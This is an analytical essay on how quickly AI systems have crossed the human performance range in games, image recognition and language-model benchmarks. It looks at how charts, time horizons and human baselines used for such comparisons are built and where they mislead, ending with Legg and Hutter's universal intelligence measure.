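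The last part of Go programs' rise from beginner to superhuman looks much more like Bostrom's forecast. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander of the blog Slate Star Codex recalls that this part of the record once persuaded him that Yudkowsky was right. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old with an 11-stone head start. As late as September 2015, as far as Alexander knew, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol six months later. Alexander changed his mind because Grace's longer record showed that programs had improved fairly steadily for decades before that jump. Programs therefore improved slowly until they neared professional level and then passed the best professionals very quickly, so anyone who watched only professional games would have seen almost no warning.

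Machines took more than 33 years, and perhaps 38, to pass from beginner to better than any human at English draughts, or checkers, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). Arthur Samuel demonstrated a program on television in 1956, but nobody seems to know how well it played. Part of the evidence that it had reached beginner level is a report that IBM's share price rose 15 points when the company showed the program to shareholders. By 1962 Samuel's program had beaten Robert Nealey, who became Connecticut champion four years later.

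AI Impacts treats 1994 as the year machines became better than any human at draughts. That year the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of pancreatic cancer. Chinook took the title without ever having beaten him in a match. On a strict definition of superhuman, six draws aren't enough. A cautious reader could instead choose 2007, when Schaeffer's team finished its unbeatable program, in which case going from beginner to superhuman took up to 51 years.

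The StarCraft case ends before AI reached superhuman performance. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, starts the interval in 1998, when the game came out. The game's own computer opponents could see things hidden from human players, so Korzekwa asked people who write StarCraft programs whether a program without this advantage could have beaten a new player at the time, and they thought it could. The interval ends in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional MaNa 5–0. Korzekwa gives its length as about 21 years, although the dates are 20 years apart.

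MaNa had finished about 13th in that year's championship standings, so beating him showed only that the program played at a high professional level. A later version could beat 99.8% of players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019). Among 100,000 players, that would leave 200 it couldn't reliably beat. The comparison also depends on how fast the program is allowed to give commands, because a machine that clicks faster than any person can win without planning better.

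StarCraft shows that a crossing time reveals little about effort. According to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, DeepMind and the game's publisher announced their project in November 2016. AlphaStar beat MaNa about two years later. These dates alone don't show whether a laboratory with DeepMind's resources that started in 2005 would have made the crossing faster or failed because of the methods and hardware of the time.

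### Photographs and poker

Among AI Impacts' cases, machines crossed the human range fastest in the contest on the ImageNet photographs. A system could name five categories for each picture and was right if one of them matched the label. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the bottom of the human range at an error rate of 19%, the median of five people who tried the task for the report and got between 11% and 26% wrong. It sets the top at 5.1%, the error rate of one trained annotator. AlexNet, a neural network, passed the bottom in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and another network passed the top in 2015 with 4.5%.

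Nobody competes at ImageNet the way people compete at chess, so the top of this range is the score of one person with some practice. Someone who had trained for years might have scored much higher, and machines would then have taken longer to cross the range.

The measured time also depends on how the levels are defined. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that took its question from AI Impacts, treats the same 5.1% error rate as average human performance, about twice that rate as beginner level, and half of it as superhuman. By those definitions, machines went from beginner in 2013 to superhuman in 2017. Four years is still short, so the contrast with chess holds under either set of definitions.

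The project also covers limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. It counts 18 years from Loki, which played "better than average" in 1997, to Cepheus, which by 2015 no opponent could expect to beat. The count leaves out the lower part of the human range, since programmers mostly tested their programs against professionals and other programs. The end date is also open to dispute. A program called Polaris beat a team of professionals in 2008, and ending the count there would give 11 years.

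| Task | Start | End | Crossing time | With other end points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rating of about 800, 1957 | Rating above every human's, 2006 | 49 years | 40 to 56 years |
| Go | Better than beginners, by 1987 | Better than the top player, 2017 | Over 30 years | Longer if programs passed beginners earlier |
| Draughts | Beginner level, about 1956 to 1961 | Drew with the champion, 1994 | 33 to 38 years | Up to 51 years |
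| StarCraft | Beginner level, 1998 | High professional level, 2018 | 20 years, unfinished | Longer if the end is superhuman |
| Limit hold 'em | Above average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 years, without the lower part | 11 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | One trained person, 2015 | 3 years | 4 years |

Chess and ImageNet also differ in how long machines spent below the human range. The first complete chess program may already have played like a human beginner. If so, machines spent almost no time below the range and half a century in it. Image recognition followed the pattern Bostrom described. Researchers worked on it for more than 14 years before a system matched an untrained person, but systems then took only three years to pass a trained one.

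Alexander suggests an explanation that would fit both cases. Brains evolved for tasks such as seeing and moving, and people have to adapt the same machinery to play chess, which is a very different task. He compares this to a child who owns a powerful computer that runs only Minecraft and has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. A bad chess player might then be close to the worst possible, which would put nearly all of the scale inside the human range. Almost everyone sees well, so the human range in vision would be narrow and high on the scale. Alexander doubts the explanation because driving uses vision and movement, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to him to have been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

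Alexander also considers whether human intelligence varies enormously. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimeters, a spread almost as large as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's, though he says brain volume is a weak guide to intelligence. If intelligence does vary that much, AI would take a long time to cross the human range in subjects such as science and politics. But evolution would also have increased intelligence hugely in a short time, which suggests that engineers might be able to scale it up easily once they knew how.

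### Models that do many tasks

In each of these cases, engineers built the system for one task. Large language models are a better test of the argument because Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about general intelligence. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, July 2026) reviews how quickly such models have overtaken human experts and concludes that they have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level or better in one to two years.

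One of their clearest examples is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They report that when it was introduced in late 2023, people with doctoral-level expertise scored 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes they later recognized, while the best model scored 39%. By December 2024, OpenAI's o3 had reached 87.7%. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof helped earn a silver-medal score of 28 out of 42 points in 2024. In 2025, a DeepMind model scored 35, working from the problems in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit.

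The Olympiad result is especially good evidence because the problems were new and the organizers certified the score. Other comparisons need more caution. Margondai and colleagues report a study of difficult medical cases in which an AI system diagnosed 80% to 85.5% correctly and doctors averaged 20%. But the doctors were generalists who couldn't use a search engine or consult colleagues, as they could at work. Some test questions may also have been in the models' training data. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, models could often identify the faulty file from a description of the problem alone, and did so much more often for projects in the test than for others.

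The one-to-two-year figure covers a shorter distance than AI Impacts' crossing times. It starts below expert level, possibly well above a beginner, and ends at a typical expert instead of the best person alive. Even an Olympiad gold medal doesn't mark the best person, since about one contestant in twelve wins one. A fairer comparison would be with progress in chess from an average player's rating of 1500 to a professional's rating of about 2200, which would have taken roughly 16 years at the average rate of 42 points a year. The newer models are still around ten times as fast.

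Language models also improved on several tasks at once, without a separate system for each. On the Graduate Record Examination, a test for applicants to graduate schools, GPT-3.5 reached the 25th percentile in mathematics and the 63rd in verbal reasoning. Its successor, GPT-4, reached the 80th and the 99th, according to OpenAI figures reported in *Skeptic* magazine.

AI had overtaken people less completely on longer work. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on AI research tasks from Stanford's AI Index, in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. In OpenAI's GDPval, which uses work products from 44 occupations, graders judged the best 2025 model as good as or better than the human professional in just under half of the tasks. Performance on GDPval had roughly tripled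 in a year. Given what frontier models could do by late 2026, the 32-hour result is probably out of date for software.

When machines pass human level also depends on how reliable they must be. METR estimates that the length of task models can complete half the time doubles about every seven months. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis in which the length models can complete 80% of the time is about a quarter as long. At that rate, models would reach any given length at 80% reliability about 14 months after reaching it at 50%. The delay would be longer for work that needs near-perfect reliability, and nobody has measured it well.

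### What the record can't show

A chess programmer's improvements mostly helped with chess, and people who worked on Go had to start again. Companies that train language models can spend far more on a single system because it does many kinds of work, and one improvement may raise its scores on hundreds of tests. The times recorded for games are therefore probably too long as estimates for work that language models can do. AI Impacts cautions that most of its cases are board games, that general intelligence may behave differently, and that past cases would be a poor guide if machines began improving themselves.

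Yudkowsky has also treated the history of chess programs as relevant evidence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he proposed that each side of the debate write down how much extra ability it expects from extra investment, so that history could prove it wrong. The number of years machines took to pass from beginner to better than any human can't test those predictions, because it leaves out money, computing power and the number of people working on the problem.

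The choice of cases also makes the typical crossing look shorter than it is. Researchers can calculate a full crossing time only for tasks that machines have finished crossing, so they leave out tasks on which machines remain behind after decades of work. For example, robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to a 2026 figure that Margondai and colleagues cite.

Some very fast crossings are missing too. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that nobody holds contests between people and computers at compiling spreadsheets, because people would have no chance. Machines overtook everyone at such tasks so easily that no one recorded the crossing, and AI Impacts had not investigated arithmetic when it compiled its list. Because both the slowest and the fastest cases are missing, an average of the known crossing times would mean little.

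General-purpose models haven't followed Bostrom's forecast closely either. In 2023 they were better than most people at some written tasks, and in late 2026 they were still worse than skilled people at others. By any overall measure, they have therefore spent at least three years inside the human range, compared with "a few moments" in Bostrom's forecast and 49 years in chess.

Alexander's idea that machines are far above people at some parts of a task and far below at others helps explain how they can cross the human range quickly in each part but slowly in the task as a whole. Suppose a job requires ten skills, machines take two years to cross the human range in each, and they enter that range in a new skill every three years. They would need 29 years to surpass people at the whole job.

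## How are AI scores charted against people, and are the comparisons sound?

The best-known chart of AI progress has one line for each benchmark. Each line starts low, climbs as systems improve and crosses a level marked "human". The date of each crossing, like any date given for machines overtaking people at a task, depends on whose performance counts as human.

*Dynabench* (Kiela et al., 2021) charted AI scores against human scores to show how quickly language tests and other benchmarks were becoming too easy for models. Models took decades to pass the human score on older benchmarks, but only a few years on newer ones. According to Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, scientists and publications have since used the figure as a quick way to show that AI progress is speeding up. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024)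 is a version that covers 1998 to 2023. Voronoi's *Comparing AI vs. Human Performance in Technical Tasks* lists the eight benchmarks on which Stanford's AI Index for 2025 compares AI with people, ranging from image classification to doctoral-level science questions.

Kiela and colleagues didn't think the chart showed that machines understood language as well as people. They warned that models with "super-human" scores still failed simple challenge examples and did badly in real use. They proposed replacing fixed tests with tests that people keep expanding with questions the latest models get wrong.

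### Many tests on one chart

Benchmarks have different scoring rules, so a chart maker first has to put them on a common scale. The usual method gives each system a position:

position = (score − starting score) / (human score − starting score)

Scores can be rescaled so that the best AI score when the benchmark came out is 0 and the human score is 1. Voronoi's *AI vs. Humans* labels these points 0% and 100%. Kiela and colleagues use −1 and 0, and Our World in Data uses −100 and 0. The lines have the same shape in all three versions.

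When an AI's line crosses human level on a chart depends on which human score is used. In the ImageNet photo-labeling contest, the best system of 2010 got 71.8% of the pictures right, and AlexNet got 84.7% right in 2012. The human scores from AI Impacts, restated as accuracy, are 81% for the median untrained person, 89% for the best untrained person and 94.9% for the trained annotator. On a scale where the 2010 score is 0 and the human score is 1, AlexNet's position is (84.7 − 71.8) / (94.9 − 71.8) = 0.56 measured against the trained annotator and (84.7 − 71.8) / (81 − 71.8) = 1.40 measured against the median untrained person.

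| System | Accuracy | Human score of 81% | Human score of 89% | Human score of 94.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry, 2010 | 71.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 84.7% | 1.40 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 93.3% | 2.34 | 1.25 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, 2015 | 95.5% | 2.58 | 1.38 | 1.03 |

The machines' scores are the same in every column, but they pass the human baseline in 2012, 2014 or 2015, depending on whose score the chart uses as that baseline.

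The starting score affects how steep a line looks. Suppose people score 90% on two tests, and the first AI scores are 60% on one and 85% on the other. A gain of three percentage points raises the first test's line by 0.1 and the second's by 0.6. A steep line may therefore mean only that AI systems already scored close to people when the test came out.

The labels can mislead too. Our World in Data names each line after an ability, but its "Handwriting recognition" line shows results on a single dataset, MNIST, which contains only handwritten digits. A system could score almost perfectly on MNIST and still be unable to read a doctor's notes.

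### Why the lines flatten

No system can get more than 100% of the answers right, so every line has an upper limit. On ImageNet, that limit is (100 − 71.8) / (94.9 − 71.8) = 1.22 measured against the trained annotator, and would be 3.07 measured against the median untrained person. Lines therefore have the most room above human level on tests where the people did badly, and a line that ends far above the human mark may reflect a low human score as much as strong machine performance.

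A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. The line on the chart then goes flat, even if the systems keep improving. A system that could label photographs far more difficult than any in the test would get the same score as one that could only just manage the test.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measures a test's saturation by whether the five best models can still be distinguished by their scores. Both it and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divide the range of those scores by a measure of statistical uncertainty to get a number *R*. The saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which is near 1 when the scores are too close to separate the models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the top models' scores spanned 11.4 points, which gave an *R* of 1.23 and an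 index of 0.22. This counts as low saturation. MATH-500, a set of competition problems, had an index of 0.92.

By this measure, a test can be saturated even when some of its questions are still too hard for the best models. LiveBench had an index of 0.99 although the best models scored only about 79%, because they had all stalled at roughly the same level. A flat line on the chart comparing AI with people could therefore mean that models are near the maximum score or that they have stalled below it, and a reader has to check the raw scores to know which.

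### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR uses human working time instead of a human score. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group estimates it:

1. METR assembles over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score.
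2. It pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience, on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. It runs each AI agent six times on every task.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

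The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *b* sets how sharply success falls on longer tasks. Take a model with a horizon of two hours and a *b* of 1. It has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. To have a 99% chance, it would need a task that takes a person only about 73 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could badly distort the result.

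Individual tasks don't follow the curve closely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's chart uses human time only as a unit of task difficulty, so it has no human level. A model with a two-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take people two hours, so it hasn't matched the people who completed them. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can work alone. When agents succeed, they typically finish several times faster than people. METR's contractors lack an experienced employee's background knowledge, so the human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer.

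A scale measured in time has no upper limit, but METR's tasks limited how far it could measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that few of its tasks were too hard for the newest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

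METR published results from a larger set of tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add in their title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at METR's earlier doubling time of seven months. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with only a 20% chance of exceeding about 40 hours.

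The new tests also included work that a computer can't easily score, and models did much worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Critics have questioned the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold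 gains. Some of the rapid early growth on METR's chart may have come from AIs moving through this easier range.

The human times are another source of error. METR averages only successful attempts, so a task that most people failed can look no harder than one that everyone finished in the same time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's chart is much better evidence of how fast models are improving than of their exact horizons.

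Time horizons measured on METR's tasks also don't carry over directly to jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from how the extrapolated horizons were produced, by converting models' scores on another index into METR's units. But METR itself says its tasks are much tidier than most paid work, and agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

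### Placing experts on the models' scale

Another approach combines many benchmarks into one scale and then adds people to it. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind built such a scale for models, called the Rosetta Stone. They estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from a large table of scores. Two models can be compared even if they weren't run on the same benchmarks, because other models that were run on some from each set link them.

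The results are hard to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, has a capability of 2.54, which means little without something to compare it with. In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab looked up published human scores on the same benchmarks and entered groups of people into the table as if they were models:

| Group | Capability | When models pass it | Human scores used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 | Multi-subject exam 34.5%; school science 88.4%; trivia 79.7% |
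| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 | School arithmetic 96.8%; competition mathematics 40%; graduate science outside their field 21.9%; computer tasks 72.4% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 | Graduate science in their field 69.7% and 81.2%; multi-subject exam 89.8% |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | Nearly reached by GPT-5, at 2.81 | Very hard mathematics 35%; finance questions 79.6% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) | Competition mathematics 90%; GeoBench 90% |

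The October 2027 date comes from extending a straight line through the best models' past scores, and the lab gives a 95% confidence interval of May 2027 to March 2028.

There are far too few human data to support a date that precise. The top-performer level is based on two scores, one from a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the other from the best player on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. The medalist scored 90% on problems from every level of difficulty, but the lab entered this as a score on the hardest level, which probably makes top performers look better than they are.

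A small error in the top performers' level would change the projected date considerably. Models would have to gain about 0.8 a year to get from GPT-5's 2.81 in August 2025 to 4.53 in October 2027. At that rate, if the true top-performer level were 4.03 instead of 4.53, models would reach it seven or eight months sooner, before the lab's confidence interval begins.

Several of the other entries aren't ordinary test scores either. The experts' 89.8% on the multi-subject exam is an estimate by the test's makers. The 79.6% in finance is the rate at which experts agreed with one another. The skilled generalists' 21.9% in graduate science is below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. That version of the test keeps only questions that most non-experts got wrong, which partly explains their low score.

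A deeper problem is that the single scale rates questions by how hard AI finds them, which can differ from how hard people find them. Someone who can answer a doctoral-level chemistry question can nearly always answer a common-sense question too, but AI models have often managed the first and failed the second. The lab therefore left out 8 of its 38 benchmarks, keeping mainly technical and scientific ones. When it put them back, average people came out above the experts, because the average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which the scale rates as hard, while the experts had taken science tests. When the lab filled in missing scores with guesses, most expert groups moved back above average people, but average people were still rated too high.

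One commenter objected that the claims couldn't be true as stated, because average people, skilled generalists and experts all still have jobs. The lab replied that real experts took these tests under time limits and did worse than the models, and that it had never claimed more than that. This reply defends the scores but not labels such as "domain expert", which suggests someone who can do a job, when the data only measure how that person did on a few closed questions. The lab plans to add more scales and harder benchmarks.

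By late 2026, AI had proved long-standing mathematical conjectures that no top performer had managed to prove. The 2027 date is therefore too late for at least one field and may be far too early for others.

### Where the human scores come from

Human scores are often the least carefully collected numbers on a chart. ImageNet's human score came from two people who had learned to recognize many of the contest's categories. AI Impacts traces the human error rate of 5.1% to the better of the two, who practiced on a few hundred pictures and then labeled 1,500 from the test. That person beat GoogLeNet, which got 6.8% of the same pictures wrong.

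With a sample of 1,500 pictures, the annotator's error rate over the whole test could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.0% to 6.2%. ResNet's error rate of 4.5%, the usual evidence that machines passed people in 2015, is inside that range and was measured on a different set of pictures. ResNet may therefore not have beaten even this one annotator. Systems kept improving afterward, so the doubt is mostly about when machines passed people.

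The human score on ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles, fell from 91% to 73% within two years, although human ability hadn't changed. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules use simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, tested 415 people recruited online. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives the overall result as 91% for people and 25% for GPT-4.

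Using unpublished data from the same study, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) reported 73% in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. The main difference is that the 91% counts puzzles solved within three tries, while the 73% counts only those solved on the first. People drew their answers in both cases, so drawing doesn't explain the drop. Beger and colleagues also mention only participants from the recruitment site Prolific, so they may have left out the half who came through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

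OpenAI's o3 scored 77.1%, also on its first try. That is better than people's 73%, but it can't be compared with the 91% they reached with three tries. Beger and colleagues ran o3 three times on 48 of the test grids, which allows a rough comparison. It gave 107 correct answers out of 144, and on 39 of the grids it was either right all three times or wrong all three times. So o3 must have solved between 39 and 41 of the 48 grids at least once, or 81% to 85%. The 48 grids may not be typical of the whole test, and people could learn from a failed attempt while o3's runs were independent. Even so, people were probably ahead with three tries.

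The test format also differed, since people looked at pictures while o3 got its 77.1% by reading grids of numbers. When Beger and colleagues showed o3 the pictures, its score fell to 5.6%, or to 29.2% when it could also write and run computer programs. Nobody tested people on the grids of numbers, but they would very likely have done worse than they did with pictures.

Other choices also changed the scores of both people and models. Moskvichev and colleagues excluded 67 of their original 482 participants for failing very easy puzzles or giving empty or nonsensical explanations. This is reasonable in a study of what people can do, but it raises the human average, and no similar exclusions were made for models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60.2% under the strict rules. When Beger and colleagues also accepted correct grids in the wrong format, it scored 72.5%, almost the same as people's first-try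 score.

A right answer can also come from the wrong idea. Beger and colleagues asked for the rule behind each answer and found that about 27% of o3's correct grids came from a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea. For people the figure was about 7%, though another 19% of their rules were missing or too unclear to judge. Some of o3's rules relied on the arbitrary numbers that stood for colors. With pictures, o3 had the opposite problem. It stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but drew only 29.2% correctly.

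The original puzzles have been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen them in training. For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues therefore generated 1,600 new ones. The best open-weight model they tested got 63.5% of the test grids right but solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. They give no human scores on the new puzzles, so these results don't show whether the model is above or below human level.

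ARC-AGI-1, the older and harder test that ConceptARC imitates, has at least three published human scores. Beger and colleagues cite an average of 64% on its public evaluation set. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists 77% for online workers and 98% for a panel, which got credit for a puzzle if at least two members solved it within two tries. An early version of o3 scored 88% at its highest setting. A chart could show o3 well above or well below people, depending on which published human score it used, although the scores come from different sets of puzzles.

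Researchers who have audited human baselines found that such problems are common. Simone Tedeschi and colleagues' 2023 audit, which questioned claims of superhuman performance, covered only language understanding. In 2025, Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in AI evaluations more broadly. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), they found small samples of people who were easy to recruit, people and models answering different sets of questions, and scores with no margin of error. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab adds that they judged existing baselines neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons, and that they offer a checklist for collecting better ones. The ImageNet and ConceptARC scores have several of these faults, even though the people who collected them described their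 methods unusually well.

### Building a better baseline

Google DeepMind proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a large, representative group of people. Its paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published in March 2026, divides thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testers would give an AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, keep the tasks private so that no model could train on them, and have an outside group check the results.

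People would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and access to tools. DeepMind proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, because many real-world tasks depend on skills people develop through education. The resulting profile shows, for each faculty, what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. A system could score above 95% of people in memory and below half of them in social cognition, a difference a single average would hide.

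This would fix many of the faults in the ImageNet and ConceptARC comparisons, but the sample is better suited to finding weaknesses than to proving superhuman ability. A sample of 1,000 adults would contain only a few lawyers, so a system could outperform 99% of it in legal reasoning and still be worse than most lawyers. DeepMind's earlier Levels of AGI avoided this problem by using skilled adults as the standard. According to the new framework, even a representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability, and a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need further scrutiny.

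Tools also complicate the comparison. DeepMind wants to test each system together with its built-in tools, since developers often don't disclose how the parts work, but psychologists usually restrict what people can use during a test. If a system has a calculator and the people don't, its reasoning score partly measures the calculator. Researchers still have to write many of the tests, particularly for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The profiles in the paper are for imaginary systems.

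Romero and colleagues want to compare AI with the whole world's population without testing anyone new. They start from a method called ADeLe, which rates each test question from 0 to 5 or above on 18 kinds of demand, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge. They want each level to correspond to a definite share of humanity:

level = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*)

Here *p* is the share of the world's people who would answer correctly, and the base *B* is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. With a base of 10, one person in 10 succeeds at level 1, one in 100 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 3. Researchers could then use the ratings to compare a model with people on a benchmark that no person has taken.

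Published test results don't give the world's success rate, because the test-takers, such as PISA's 15-year-olds, aren't typical of everyone. Romero and colleagues therefore use a language model to adjust the results. They give it the question, the test-takers' success rate, and descriptions of the test-takers and the world's population. The model then estimates what share of people worldwide would answer correctly, allowing for differences in schooling, age, health and language.

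The researchers checked the method on cases where they knew the answer, by having models predict a full sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as its younger members. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the adjustment helped. The best model was wrong by 3 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points for simply assuming that the subgroup was typical. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse. The models' errors averaged 12 to 16 points, and their estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted scores.

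The estimates also suggest that the same level is much harder for people to reach on some ADeLe scales than on others. The base was about 32 for volume (roughly how much material a question involves) and about 5 for knowledge, so only about one person in 33,000 would succeed at level 3 for volume, compared with about one in 130 for knowledge. Before this correction, a model at level 3 on both would look equally good at the two, though its volume result would be far more exceptional. For comprehension, the base was close to 1, so questions that ADeLe rated as harder were barely harder for people. For social understanding, questions rated as harder were actually easier for people, probably because the scale had too few difficult questions. After the correction, current AI ranked higher against people in knowledge than in its other abilities.

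*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a separate analysis that uses some of the same data, also found it feasible to place human reference points on these scales. But Romero and colleagues tested their adjustment only within groups of people who had taken the same test, and the estimates for the whole world extend far beyond those groups. They warn that the language models have Western and English-speaking biases, and that errors grew with cultural distance. Measuring the errors for the whole world would require giving the questions to a sample of the world's people, an expense the method was meant to avoid.

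## Can one scale run from human to far beyond human?

Percentile levels and IQ scores can't show how far a machine has gone past the best human, because they only give a position within a human population. Yet Good, Bostrom and many later writers describe machines "far" beyond human intelligence, as if the distance could be large or small.

Some researchers have looked for a scale that would measure how far a system's intelligence exceeds a human's. Others doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. Whether one system is more intelligent than another is a separate question from how much more intelligent it is, and a good answer to one question may leave the other open.

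### A scale that leaves people out

The most ambitious attempt at a scale is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter sought a measure that didn't refer to people. They collected informal definitions of intelligence and reduced them to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg later co-founded DeepMind and helped write its Levels of AGI, which rank systems by human percentiles.

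In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent chooses an action. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

where:

- **π** is the agent, meaning the rule by which it chooses an action given everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is one environment, such as a game. **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
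- **V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them. A long string of random digits has high complexity.
- **2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>** is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
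- **Σ** means adding up the results for every environment in the set.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. IQ tests reward the same preference. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58.

Suppose only two environments existed. In one, which Legg and Hutter also use as an example, the agent chooses "up" or "down" and earns a reward whenever its choice differs from the last one. The other is chess. The complexities and rewards below are invented:

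| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Universal intelligence | | | 0.001 | 0.100 |

The learner is terrible at chess but scores about a hundred times as high as the chess program. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program, because Deep Blue can't use even trivial patterns outside chess.

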